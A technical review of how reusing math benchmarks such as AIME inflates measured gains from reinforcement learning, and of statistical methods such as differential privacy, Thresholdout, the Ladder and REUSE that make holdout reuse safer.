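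In one experiment, Chen and colleagues compared training on five levels of problem difficulty. They chose each model's checkpoint by its accuracy on the same balanced test set they used to report results. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 79.0%. Training on three of the levels left that score unchanged, and training on the other two raised it to 81.0% and 81.5%. The largest gain is five problems out of about 200, and choosing checkpoints on the test set could have produced much of it. The smaller model gained up to 9.5 points, which is harder to attribute to selection alone.

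### Results on AIME 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published AIME 2026 scores for LIMR, Oat-Zero and the other models in the Hochlehnert study. Several papers from 2026 report scores on recent exams before and after reinforcement learning, but for other models. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) scores Qwen3-4B on four years of AIME, with 16 answers per problem. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers two models on AIME 2024 and 2025. *PRISM* (2026) reports results on AIME 2026, which came out after the team had finished all its training.

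| Paper | Model | Lead over the model without RL, AIME 2024 (points) | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning* | Qwen3-4B | 10.6 | 13.1 | – |
| *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* | First model, trained on mathematics | 18.8 | 11.2 | – |
| *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* | Second model, trained on mathematics | 2.5 | 4.4 | – |
| *PRISM* | Granite-3.3 | – | – | about 4 |
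| *PRISM* | Mistral-Small | – | – | about 8 |

Of the three models with scores on both exams, one had a smaller lead on the newer exam and two had a larger one. So the pattern that Hochlehnert and colleagues found doesn't hold for every model. The *PRISM* results are the cleanest, because neither contamination nor selection could have affected them, but their gains of 4 and 8 points amount to only one or two extra problems out of 30.

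*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives a more mixed result for AIME 2026. With only a few attempts per problem, all three trained models beat the base model on every exam. With 32 attempts, the base model solved 36.7% of AIME 2026, while two of the trained models solved 30.0% and 26.7%. Training made the models more reliable without increasing the number of problems they could solve at least once, although the differences are again two or three problems.

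AIME 2025 is no longer a fresh test for newer models. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) describes a Claude Sonnet model that answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly in about 10 tokens each, too few for any hidden reasoning. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in AIME 2026, so it had probably memorized the two 2025 answers. Even new problems can resemble older ones. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, mostly easy ones.

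A lower score on a new exam can also be hard to interpret when contamination seems unlikely. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model that scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on AIME 2025. The paper attributes the drop to harder problems because the model finished its reasoning on only 11 of the 2025 problems but answered all 11 correctly. However, a model may also finish sooner on problems it has partly memorized, so this result doesn't rule out memorization of the older exams.

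*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes how MathArena has changed since 2025. The team has retired AIME 2026 because it is too easy for leading models, which may also have seen it. For the ArXivMath benchmark, the team now draws new questions every month from recent research papers and retires each set after three months. A model's scores on sets from before and after its release are almost always very consistent, so contamination seems to add little to leading models' scores on this benchmark. This finding doesn't extend to thirty old exam problems that developers have consulted for a year.

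### An experiment that could separate the causes

To distinguish the effects of selection from those of contamination, a team would need to test the same models on three kinds of problem and keep a full record of how it chose among the models.

| Problems | Could be in the training data | Influenced the team's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Old problems that the team consulted | Yes | Yes |
| Old problems that the team set aside | Yes | No |
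| New problems | No | No |

Before training, the team would randomly split the old problems into a half to consult during tuning and a held-out half. If the final model gains more on the consulted half, reuse is the likely cause, because both halves have the same difficulty and the same chance of contamination. If the model gains more on the held-out half than on the new problems, contamination is the likely cause, provided that the new problems are equally hard.

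The main weakness of comparing results on old and new problems is that their difficulty is hard to match, as it was for the researchers who rebuilt the ImageNet test set for image recognition. The base model's own scores are unsuitable for matching difficulty, because contamination would make the old problems look easier than they are. Human results are a better measure, and so are the scores of a model that predates both sets.

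The team should also save every checkpoint and log every test score it looks at, so that it can later run the rejected checkpoints on all three sets. If the chosen checkpoint beats the rejected ones on the consulted problems but not on the ones set aside, its lead was luck. Contamination can't easily produce this pattern, because it should affect all the checkpoints roughly equally.

Few old AIME problems can be used to test models trained on DAPO-Math-17k, because of the overlap described earlier. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) kept only 80 of 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 after removing those in its training or validation data.

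The experiment would need far more problems than one exam provides. If gains on individual problems have a standard deviation of 25 points, a standard power calculation shows that detecting a 5-point difference between gains would require about 390 problems in each set. AIME, HMMT and the Brown and Carnegie Mellon university contests together had 130 problems in 2025, enough to detect a difference of about 9 points.

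Sampling more answers to each problem doesn't solve this. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) rightly treats each problem, not each answer, as one observation in its significance tests, and it keeps AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT out of both training and checkpoint selection.

New problems can be inexpensive to produce. Each of MathArena's monthly sets takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human review. But these sets contain research questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model would probably score close to zero on them, so teams that train small models still depend on the yearly contests.

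## What does the theory of adaptive data analysis guarantee?

Contests supply few new problems, so teams will keep reusing the old ones. Adaptive data analysis is the study of how many times an analyst can query the same data, choosing each query based on earlier results, before the results no longer hold for fresh data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) gave the first general method for raising that limit in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. In their method, a program keeps the holdout data and adds a little random noise to its answers.

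### A game between an analyst and a holdout

Suppose a holdout S contains n problems drawn independently from a source P. A statistical query is a function φ that gives every possible problem a number between 0 and 1. Its true answer, P[φ], is the average of φ over the source. If φ(x) is a model's chance of solving problem x, then P[φ] is the model's fresh-data score, and S[φ], the average of φ over the n holdout problems, is its benchmark score without decoding noise.

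The analyst, who may be a person or a script, plays a game with the program that keeps S:

1. The analyst sends a query.
2. The program returns an answer.
3. The analyst uses all the answers so far to choose the next query, and the game continues for k queries.

The program succeeds if every answer is within a tolerance τ of the true one. A guarantee allows a small probability of failure, β, but it must hold for every source and every analyst, including one who is trying to make the program fail.

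### Queries fixed in advance

If the analyst writes down a query before anyone draws the problems, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading average:

Pr(|S[φ] − P[φ]| > τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2τ²n).

For k such queries, the chance that at least one average misses by more than τ is no larger than the sum of the k separate chances, or 2k exp(−2τ²n). This step is called a union bound. Setting the sum equal to β and solving for n gives

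n ≥ ln(2k/β) / (2τ²).

With a tolerance of 5 points and a 5% chance of failure, one query needs 738 problems, 100 queries need 1,659 and 10,000 queries need 2,580. The number of queries appears only inside a logarithm, so it matters little compared with the tolerance. With the 30 problems of one AIME, the formula guarantees the answer to even a single query only to within 25 points.

### The step that fails

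Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the query is fixed and the problems are drawn at random. An analyst who uses the first answer to choose the second query is using information about S, so the inequality no longer applies to the second query. In an extreme case, a query could equal 1 on the n holdout problems and 0 on all others, so its holdout average would be 1 and its true answer close to 0. Writing that query requires knowing S, but a series of answers can reveal enough about S to write a similar one.

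The union bound still works if it covers every query the analyst might have asked. Suppose the program rounds its answers to the nearest 5 points, so that each answer has 21 possible values. An analyst following a fixed strategy has one possible first query, at most 21 possible second queries, at most 21² possible third queries, and fewer than 21^k in total. Replacing k with 21^k in the formula gives

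n ≥ (k ln 21 + ln(2/β)) / (2τ²).

For 100 queries, the required number of problems rises from 1,659 to about 62,000, not counting the rounding error. It grows in proportion to the number of queries, k, rather than to its logarithm.

Teams can use fewer problems if they make their choices in batches. For example, a team that scores 100 checkpoints in five batches of 20, changing the training between batches, could score each batch on a separate fifth of the holdout. The queries in a batch then don't depend on the problems that score them, so the original formula applies and the team needs about 8,300 problems in total. Dwork and colleagues also give a version that needs less data, because it moves to a new part of the data only after detecting that the analyst has overfitted the current one.

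### The majority-vote attack

The proportional cost is real when the program returns exact averages. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how an analyst with no skill can obtain a high score on a hidden test of n yes-or-no questions:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of the kept lists give, and submit the result.

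A random list's score has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The upper half of a normal curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the middle, so the lists kept for scoring above 50% have an average score of 0.5 + 0.4/√n. This is also the probability that a kept list is right on any particular question.

About k/2 lists survive. On each question, the right answers among them outnumber the wrong ones by an average of 0.4k/√n, with a standard deviation of √(k/2). The average lead is thus 0.56√(k/n) standard deviations, and the majority is right with probability

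Φ(0.56√(k/n)) ≈ 0.5 + 0.225√(k/n),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The approximation holds when k is well below n.

| Submissions per question (k/n) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score on the hidden test | 57% | 61% | 71% | 87% |

On new questions, the combined list would still score 50%. On a test of 4,000 questions, 200 submissions are enough to inflate its score by 5 points. Only the last submission depends on earlier answers, so a single adaptive step can cause this much inflation.

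Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public leaderboard. The final list got a strongly inflated score on the leaderboard but did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. The attack works even with imprecise scores, because their theorem requires each score to be accurate only to within 1/√n, which is 1.6 points with 4,000 public labels.

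Random guessing would fail on tests like AIME, so Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, adapt the attack by combining two real models. The attacker submits thousands of combinations, each with a random rule that decides which model answers each question, then keeps the promising ones and takes a majority vote on which model to use. The attack exploits questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

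Allouah and Duchi ran the attack on saved results from four language-model benchmarks, with 250 trials on each. The attacker saw a combination's score on each task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. In 88% to 100% of trials, the final combination ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. They leave open how often ordinary development causes similar damage.

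### What noise hides

The majority-vote attack works because each score reveals a little about every answer. If the program adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each score, some lists pass the 50% mark because of the noise, so the kept lists are less informative. Their average advantage is multiplied by s/√(s² + σ²), where s = 1/(2√n) is the standard deviation of the true scores.

For 4,000 questions, s is 0.8 points. Adding noise of 4 points cuts an attacker's advantage to about a fifth. An attacker who makes 4,000 submissions then scores 54% instead of 71%, and would need about 27 times as many submissions to reach 71%. The noise harms an honest developer much less, since a single score is still accurate to within a few points.

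When σ is much larger than s, the attack inflates the final score by about 0.11√k/(nσ). If the noise is about as large as the tolerance τ, keeping the inflation below τ requires on the order of √k/τ² holdout problems, compared with k/τ² when exact scores are reported. Making 100 times as many queries then requires 10 times as many problems, rather than 100 times as many. This calculation covers only one attack, and extending it to every possible analyst requires a general measure of how much information the answers reveal.

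### Differential privacy

Researchers had already developed such a measure to protect people's records in databases. A randomized program A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one item, and any set O of possible outputs,

Pr(A(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × Pr(A(S′) ∈ O) + δ.

If ε is 0.05 and δ is zero, replacing one problem can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.05, so someone who sees the output can learn little about any single problem.

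Adding noise to the average from the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|x|/b), achieves this. Replacing one problem changes the average by at most 1/n, so it changes the density of any particular answer by a factor of at most exp(1/(nb)). With b = 1/(nε), this bound is e^ε.

Privacy limits overfitting to the holdout. Suppose a private procedure produces a query φ from the holdout, and x is one of the holdout problems. Replacing x with another random problem before the procedure ran would have led to a similar distribution of queries, and x would have been a fresh problem for all of them. So the expected value of φ(x) is at most e^ε times its expected value on a fresh problem, plus δ. On average, the holdout score can therefore exceed the fresh-data score by at most e^ε − 1 + δ, or 5.1 points in the example.

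The argument covers queries that the analyst chooses because of two properties of differential privacy:

- **Post-processing:** anything computed from private answers alone is also private. The analyst's next query is such a computation, however complicated the analyst's reasoning.
- **Composition:** a series of private answers is private too, with a larger ε.

Older measures of stability limit how much a learning algorithm's result changes when one data point changes. They also rule out overfitting in a single analysis, but Dwork and colleagues point out that the older measures lack both of these properties.

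### From order k to order √k

The argument above limits only the average overstatement, but the game requires a stronger result, which a transfer theorem gives. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) proved one version in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*. If a program is differentially private with a small enough ε and δ, and its answers are all close to the holdout averages, then with high probability they are all close to the true averages as well. The program must therefore add enough noise to be private but not so much that its answers become useless.

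The way privacy accumulates over many answers determines the size of the holdout. By the simplest rule, k answers with privacy ε₀ each have a total ε of kε₀. A more careful analysis gives about ε₀√(2k ln(1/δ)) when ε₀ is small, because the information that different answers leak partly cancels, like the steps of a random walk. Ignoring logarithms and constants:

1. The transfer theorem needs a total ε of about τ, so each answer can have ε₀ = τ/√k.
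2. Laplace noise at that level has a scale of 1/(nε₀) = √k/(nτ).
3. The noise must be no larger than τ, which requires n ≥ √k/τ².

With the simpler rule, the same steps give a required holdout size of order k/τ², which is no better than reporting exact averages. The original 2014 theorem required a holdout of order √k/τ^2.5, and Bassily and colleagues reduced this to √k/τ², again ignoring logarithmic factors.

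The ignored constants are very large. *Sampling Without Compromising Accuracy in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) states the transfer theorem with an ε of τ/64 and noise of at most τ/8. For 100 queries, a 5-point tolerance and a 5% chance of failure, those constants and the Laplace recipe above give a holdout of about 120 million problems, compared with 62,000 for the simple counting argument. The square-root guarantee needs a smaller holdout than the counting argument only after hundreds of millions of queries, so it can't justify reusing a benchmark of a few hundred problems.

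### Thresholdout

Many queries don't need an answer from the holdout. If a model's training-set score is close to its score on fresh data, a developer only needs to confirm that. Thresholdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, returns the training-set score when it is close to the holdout score. Otherwise, it answers from the holdout and uses up part of a limited budget.

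Its inputs are a training set, a holdout, a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget of B corrections. It runs as follows:

1. Draw Laplace noise of scale 2σ and add it to T to get a working threshold. The analyst then can't work out exactly where the threshold lies.
2. When a query arrives, check the budget. If no corrections remain, refuse to answer.
3. Compute the query's average on the training set and on the holdout. Draw new Laplace noise of scale 4σ and add it to the working threshold for this comparison only.
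4. If the two averages differ by no more than this noisy threshold, return the training average unchanged. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
5. If they differ by more, return the holdout average plus Laplace noise of scale σ. Reduce the budget by one and draw a new working threshold.

Suppose the threshold T is 4 points and a model scores 62% on the training set and 60% on the holdout. If we ignore the noise, Thresholdout returns 62%. If the holdout score is 50% instead, it returns about 50% and deducts one correction from the number remaining.

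The privacy cost comes mainly from the corrections. For m queries, the required holdout size is of order

(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The number of queries appears only inside logarithms, as it does for queries fixed in advance. So an analyst can ask a number of queries exponential in n, as long as the number of corrections grows more slowly than n². But the constants are again large, and the theorem's explicit formula requires about 69 million problems for 1,000 queries, ten corrections, a 5-point tolerance and a 5% chance of failure.

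Thresholdout also needs a training score that is usually close to the holdout score. A model trained on DAPO-Math-17k may score very differently on those problems and on AIME, so nearly every query could use up a correction. The theorem allows any other estimate in place of the training score. For example, a team could use the score on a separate validation set, drawn from the same source as the holdout, that its developers could consult freely. A one-sided version of Thresholdout uses up a correction only when the training score or its replacement is too high.

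### The experiment with random labels

The 2015 paper tests Thresholdout on synthetic data. The training set and the holdout each contained 10,000 examples. Each example had 10,000 attributes drawn from a normal distribution and a random label of +1 or −1, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The team also published an overview of its work in *Science* that year.

The analyst measured each attribute's correlation with the label in both the training set and the ordinary holdout. The analyst kept the attributes whose two correlations had the same sign and were each at least one standard deviation from zero. The classifier predicted the label by a vote of the kept attributes with the largest training correlations. With 500 attributes, it scored over 63% on both sets but about 50% on new data.

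The arithmetic of the majority-vote attack explains this figure. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass the filter by chance, and their holdout correlations average about 0.015 in absolute value. Their sum leans toward the right label by 0.34 standard deviations, which gives a holdout accuracy of Φ(0.34), or 63%. Because the analyst had used the holdout to choose the attributes, a good holdout score was no longer evidence of accuracy on new data.

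Dwork and colleagues then ran the same procedure through Thresholdout with a threshold of 0.04 and a noise setting of 0.01. For most attributes, the training and holdout correlations differed by less than the threshold, so Thresholdout repeated the training value and revealed almost nothing about the holdout. The final classifier did well on the training set, but Thresholdout reported an accuracy near 50%. When the training and holdout averages differed by less than the threshold, its reports could be off by up to 4 points.

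In another experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, enough for an ideal classifier to reach about 61% accuracy. Thresholdout did not prevent the analyst from finding a good classifier.

These experiments used less noise than the proof requires, and they used Gaussian instead of Laplace noise. They show that Thresholdout can work with 10,000 examples against this particular analyst, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it at that size.

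### Limits on any method

Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no program with a practical running time can stay accurate against every analyst on slightly more than n³ adaptive queries to a holdout of n examples. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to order n². Noisy averages can already handle nearly n² queries, so a holdout that grows with the square root of the number of queries is essentially the smallest that practical programs can use.

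The proofs construct an analyst who defeats the program. The analyst knows the source of the data but not which n items the program received. In Hardt and Ullman's version:

1. The analyst asks about n² queries based on a fingerprinting code, a technique for tracing a pirated film to the customer who leaked it. Accurate answers to these queries expose one item in the holdout.
2. The analyst excludes that item and repeats the process until only a constant number of items remain unknown.
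3. The analyst asks a query that avoids the exposed items. The program now has too little data to answer it accurately.

Encryption prevents the program from learning anything useful from the queries' values on items outside the holdout set. Hardt and Ullman's proof therefore assumes, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). The proof doesn't need this assumption for programs whose answers depend only on a query's values on the holdout items, such as those that report plain or noisy averages.

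The items must also be complex enough that the number of possible items, which is 2^d if each has d yes-or-no attributes, grows faster than any power of n. Otherwise a large holdout could contain nearly every possible item in the right proportions, and its averages would be accurate for any query.

A program with unlimited computing power can do much better when d is moderate. Bassily and colleagues give a method whose holdout size grows with log k and √d, but its running time grows with 2^d, the number of possible items. With 100 attributes, that number exceeds 10^30. Steinke and Ullman show that when d is of order n², the n² limit applies to every program, even one with unlimited computing power.

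These are worst-case results. An ordinary developer doesn't know the full distribution of future problems and isn't trying to reconstruct the test, so reuse may do far less harm in practice. The proofs also assume that every query must get an accurate answer. A leaderboard that only has to track the best score so far, as Blum and Hardt's Ladder does, can avoid the limit.

### What the guarantee covers

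If every reported score is within τ of the model's expected score on fresh data, the model with the highest reported score is at most 2τ worse than the best model the team tested, and its reported score is at most τ too high. These bounds hold however the team arrived at its candidates. They don't cover how much scores vary between training seeds.

The guarantee also requires the developers to learn about the holdout only through the program's answers. Contamination breaks this condition, and adding noise to an inflated holdout average doesn't remove the inflation. Thresholdout can't protect AIME 2024 either, because its problems are public and developers can see which ones a model fails.

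The theory also assumes that the holdout problems are independent draws from the source of interest. Contest organisers plan an exam's mix of topics and difficulty, so its problems are not quite independent. The guarantee doesn't extend to problems from other sources, such as research problems or questions from a company's customers.

These methods also cannot fix a badly designed test. If a science test always lists the correct option first and a model learns to pick the first option, a differentially private score could accurately predict the model's performance on new questions with the same flaw but greatly overstate the model's scientific ability.

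## Can a test set be reused safely if it reveals less?

A team tuning a model needs to know which version is the best so far and roughly how good it is, but doesn't need an accurate score for every version it discards. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder, a rule for running a leaderboard, around this weaker requirement. They define the leaderboard error as the largest gap at any point between the displayed score and the true score of the best submission so far.

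The Ladder avoids the limit of about n² queries because it can respond to most submissions by repeating the score already displayed, which gives the analyst very little information.

### The Ladder

The Ladder has one setting, a step size η. For each submission, it does the following:

1. Score the submission on the holdout.
2. If the score beats the displayed score by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and display it.
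3. Otherwise, leave the display unchanged. The developer doesn't learn the submission's own score.

Suppose η is 2 points and the display shows 60%. A submission that scores 61.5% changes nothing, while one that scores 62.6% raises the display to 62%. Small improvements can still add up, because the Ladder compares each submission with the displayed score. If three successive versions each gain 0.9 points, the third raises the display.

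The error bound comes from counting what the developer could have seen. Each change raises the display by about one step or more, so the display can change only about 1/η times, or 50 times with steps of 2 points. A list of when it changed, and to what value, describes all the feedback from k submissions. There are roughly (k/η)^(1/η) such lists, compared with 21^k when a program reports every score to the nearest 5 points. Each list determines the developer's submissions without further reference to the holdout, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply again. Blum and Hardt obtain

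Pr(leaderboard error > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4k/η) + 1).

A smaller step makes the display more precise but lets it change more often. With the best compromise, the error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

For a total error of 5 points and a 5% chance of failure, the best step is about 1.7 points. With that step, the Ladder's bound requires about 283,000 problems for 100 submissions and 411,000 for 10,000. Reporting every rounded score requires about 62,000 problems for 100 submissions but 6 million for 10,000. By these bounds, the Ladder needs fewer problems only if a team makes at least several hundred submissions.

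Blum and Hardt also prove that no rule can reduce the error below order √(log k/n), even if the developer fixes all the submissions in advance. For an error of τ, the Ladder needs a holdout of order 1/τ³, while the lower limit is of order 1/τ². Allouah and Duchi note that the Shaky Ladder, a later version with added noise, needs order 1/τ^2.5.

The guarantee assumes one display for each test set. If every team in a competition has its own display, a developer with several accounts can combine what their displays reveal. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the required holdout grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same problem could arise within one team if it keeps a separate best score for each of ten training methods and uses all ten to guide its work. Blum and Hardt's more cautious design has one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard, so extra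 accounts don't help.

### A step size taken from the data

A fixed step can be too coarse late in a project, when improvements are small. Blum and Hardt's parameter-free version replaces the fixed step η with the standard error of the difference between two models. It computes the difference in score between the new submission and the current best on each problem, calculates the standard deviation s of these differences, and updates the displayed score only if the new submission leads by more than s/√n.

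Suppose two models give different results on 50 of 500 problems. If the new model wins 30 of these and loses 20, it leads by 2 points, which is more than the standard error of 1.4, so it passes. If it wins 28 and loses 22, it leads by only 1.2 points and does not pass. When two models fail on mostly the same problems, the standard error of the lead is smaller, so a smaller lead is enough.

A lead of one standard error corresponds to a significance test at roughly the 15% level, which is a lenient standard. Blum and Hardt describe the test as a heuristic because it doesn't correct for repeated testing or for the developer's use of earlier results. The theorem for the fixed-step Ladder doesn't cover this version.

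The Ladder did well against the majority-vote attack, though. Blum and Hardt strengthened the attack by combining only the random lists that had raised the displayed score, but the score was still no more inflated than the best of k random lists would normally be. Each new high score is harder to beat than the last, so k random lists produce only about log k new highs, and the attacker has few lists to combine.

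Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. The parameter-free Ladder produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle's own system, with a few swaps among the top ten, where most entries were too close for a significance test to separate. The replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard with little overfitting, as in this contest. It can't show how much overfitting the Ladder would prevent.

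### One bit per submission

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduce the feedback to a single bit. Their program reports only whether a submission beat the best score so far, by any margin. Before the project starts, the team fixes the number of submissions, T, and the number of improvements, K, after which the program stops giving feedback.

The one-bit bound also comes from counting possible feedback:

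1. The first submission always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat.
2. By the time of improvement number j, the other j − 1 improvements have occurred somewhere among the remaining T − 1 submissions. There are at most N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1) ways to place them, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.
3. For any one of these patterns, imagine feeding it to the developer without looking at the holdout. The developer would end up with a particular model. This model doesn't depend on the holdout problems, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it.
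4. The real model at improvement j is one of these N_j models. The chance that any of their scores is off by more than ε is at most 2N_j exp(−2nε²).

Setting this chance equal to an allowance δ_j and solving for ε gives the half-width of the confidence interval:

ε_j = √(ln(2N_j/δ_j) / (2n)).

The allowances δ_j must add up to the total chance of failure. With a total of 5% and seven improvements, each δ_j can be 0.05/7. The table gives half-widths in points for 50 submissions.

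| Problems in the holdout | First improvement (N = 1) | Fourth improvement (N = 18,424) | Seventh improvement (N ≈ 14 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| 500 | 7.5 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| 30 | 31 | 51 | 61 |

A test set of 5,000 problems is large enough for adaptive reuse. If the team had fixed all 50 submissions in advance and seen every score, the half-width would have been 2.8 points instead of 4.7. With 500 adaptive submissions and the same limit of seven improvements, it would have been 6.0. The ordinary Ladder's bound requires far more data because it allows about 60 changes to the display instead of seven, and each change reveals a number.

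With 30 problems, the interval is too wide to be useful. We can conclude that the seventh model is better than the first only if their intervals don't overlap, so its score must be higher by more than 7 points with 5,000 problems, 22 with 500, and 91 with 30.

Hoeffding's inequality is loosest when scores are far from 50%. When answers are marked right or wrong, Bertran and colleagues replace it with a tighter bound that uses the measured accuracy. On a 5,000-image test where the final model scored about 94%, the new bound shrank the interval from 4.7 points on each side to 2.5 below the score and 2.0 above.

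The guarantee fails if the team chooses T and K after seeing how the project went, because then the count of possible patterns is too low. It also fails if the developer sees the scores before the project ends. The team can publish the winning score afterwards, but if it then resumes tuning on the same problems, that score becomes feedback. Contamination also breaks this guarantee, as well as those in the previous section.

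In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, AI agents did about as well with one bit of feedback as with full scores. The next section describes these experiments.

### REUSE and the trustworthy promotion

When two models have answered the same problems, comparing them problem by problem is more efficient than comparing their separate confidence intervals. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* Their method, REUSE, is for systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves. It is designed so that, with 95% probability over a whole run, every change it accepts is a real improvement.

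In each round, up to K candidates compete with the current system. Problems that both systems solve, or both fail, say nothing about which is better, so REUSE ignores them. If a candidate wins on n₊ of the M remaining problems, the sign test gives the probability of doing at least that well by tossing a fair coin:

p-value = Pr(at least n₊ heads in M tosses).

If several candidates pass the test, REUSE promotes the one with the largest lead. The process that proposes changes receives only the identity of the promoted candidate, if any, and never a score from the evaluation set. It may use separate development data freely.

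The test would be valid at the usual 5% level for a single comparison fixed in advance. In a long run, the candidates depend on earlier promotions, which depended on the same problems. REUSE handles this by dividing the 5% among all the comparisons that could ever occur. Before round t, if there have been p promotions, they could have happened in C(t − 1, p) combinations of rounds, with K possible winners each time. Every comparison in round t therefore receives an error budget of

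δ = α × 1/[t(t + 1)] × 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] / [C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)],

where α is the total, here 0.05. The two fractions after α divide the total among rounds and among numbers of earlier promotions. Each set of fractions sums to 1, so the total never exceeds α, however long the run lasts. The extra factor of K covers the choice among the current candidates.

By default, REUSE allocates half of each budget to the sign test and half to a lower limit for the size of the gain. With one candidate in the first round, the budget is 0.05 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.0125, which leaves 0.00625 for the test. Seven wins out of seven give a p-value of 1/128, or 0.0078, which is too high, but eight out of eight give 1/256, or 0.0039, which is low enough. The first promotion therefore requires the candidate to win at least eight problems on which the models differ if it loses none, or at least ten if it loses one.

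Eight wins without a loss on a 30-problem AIME is a gain of 27 percentage points. The table shows how the requirement rises as the run continues, for one candidate per round.

| Round | Earlier promotions | Fewest wins needed, with no losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 14 |
| 10 | 1 | 18 |
| 50 | 0 | 18 |
| 50 | 3 | 36 |

A fourth promotion in round 50 is therefore impossible on a 30-problem test and difficult on a 500-problem one. If two models differ on 50 of the 500 problems, the new model needs to win 35 of them in the first round, a lead of 4 points. By round 50, with three earlier promotions, it needs to win 47, a lead of 8.8 points. Tuning usually brings smaller gains as it goes on, so the required lead grows as real improvements become harder to detect.

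This drawback is partly unavoidable. Sun, Zeng and colleagues construct a proposer that sees only promotion decisions but can still defeat a broad class of rules whose thresholds rise too slowly. It submits changes that exploit quirks of the evaluation set, records which are promoted, and combines those into a final candidate that scores higher on those problems but isn't better.

### Two hundred rounds on forest data

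Sun, Zeng and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of tree cover on a piece of land. In each of 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed up to eight changes to a small prediction program. The evaluation set had either 2,000 or 10,000 examples. They used a further 50,000 examples, withheld from every method, to check whether each promotion was a real improvement. The table gives results for five of the eight methods, from 30 runs with the smaller evaluation set.

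| Promotion rule | Promotions | False promotions | Final real gain (points) | Overstatement of the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 390 | 75 (19.2%) | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Highest score wins, with changes to any of the four best programs ("Elite") | 429 | 89 (20.7%) | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 193 | 4 (2.1%) | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Divide 5% equally among 1,600 comparisons | 38 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
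| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

REUSE made no false promotions with 10,000 examples either, while the highest-score rule still made 71. But those false promotions did little damage to the final program, since the highest-score rule led to the same real gain as REUSE and overstated it by less than half a point. In this experiment, REUSE would not have helped a team that only wanted a good final model. It is more useful to a team that needs to know which of its changes worked.

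The experiment also doesn't show that correcting for adaptive reuse was necessary. The rule that divided 5% equally among 1,600 comparisons doesn't account for adaptivity, yet it made no false promotions. It made far fewer real promotions than REUSE, but much of REUSE's advantage came from screening changes on a development set of 20,000 examples. In a follow-up with 2,000 examples, REUSE consulted the evaluation set only about four times per run. A variant that consulted it in every round averaged one promotion per run, compared with 3.2 for standard REUSE and 1.3 for the equal division. Few post-training teams have 20,000 spare problems that resemble their test.

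Another follow-up shows that the final test, on the evaluation set, matters when screening is weak. The researchers cut the development set to 500 examples and let through any change that looked even slightly better. Without the final test, 5 of 10 runs accepted at least one false improvement. REUSE, which kept the test, rejected all nine bad candidates that reached it, and none of its 47 promotions were false.

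REUSE's guarantee about the size of the gain is much weaker than its guarantee about direction. REUSE certifies a minimum total improvement by adding up the lower limits from each promotion. In ten runs with 2,000 examples, the certified minimum averaged 0.7 points, while the real gain averaged 6.4. Each promotion adds a margin of error, so comparing the final system directly with the original, which involves only one margin, can give a much tighter limit.

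### Several benchmarks and many definitions of best

The Ladder and the one-bit rule both compare models on a single score. Developers of reasoning models usually look at several benchmarks, and users care about them to different degrees. Allouah and Duchi study leaderboards where users choose how much weight to give each benchmark and see the best score so far under that weighting.

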